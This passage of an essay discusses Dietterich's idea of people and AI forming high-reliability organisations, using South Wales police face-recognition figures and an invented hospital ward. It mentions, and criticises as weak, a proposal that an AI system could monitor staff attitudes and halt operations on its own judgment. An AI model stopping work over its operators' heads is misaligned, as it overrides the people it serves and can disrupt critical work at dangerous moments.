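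Dietterich is more hopeful than these critics. He argues that people and AI together should form a high-reliability organisation, in which AI systems monitor themselves and their human colleagues for anomalies and near misses. He would even let an AI system halt operations if it detected overconfidence or complacency in the team. This seems the weakest part of his proposal, because people who know that software is assessing their attitudes may become more guarded, and a false alarm could stop the work at a dangerous moment.

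Dietterich's most useful recommendation is to deploy AI only where the surrounding organisation can achieve high reliability, which does not depend on changing anyone's attitude. When police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, it correctly picked out 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers with enough time could check every alarm, but a single officer confronting someone who may be armed could not, so Dietterich would not put the same technology in that officer's body camera.

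The invented hospital can apply the same test to each ward and shift. If the cancer ward has two nurses for twenty-four patients on a Sunday night, they may not have time to answer the tool's warnings or to look for the cases it misses. Telling them to care more about safety would not change that. Until the hospital finds a third nurse, it should leave the tool off on that shift and use the paper checklist.
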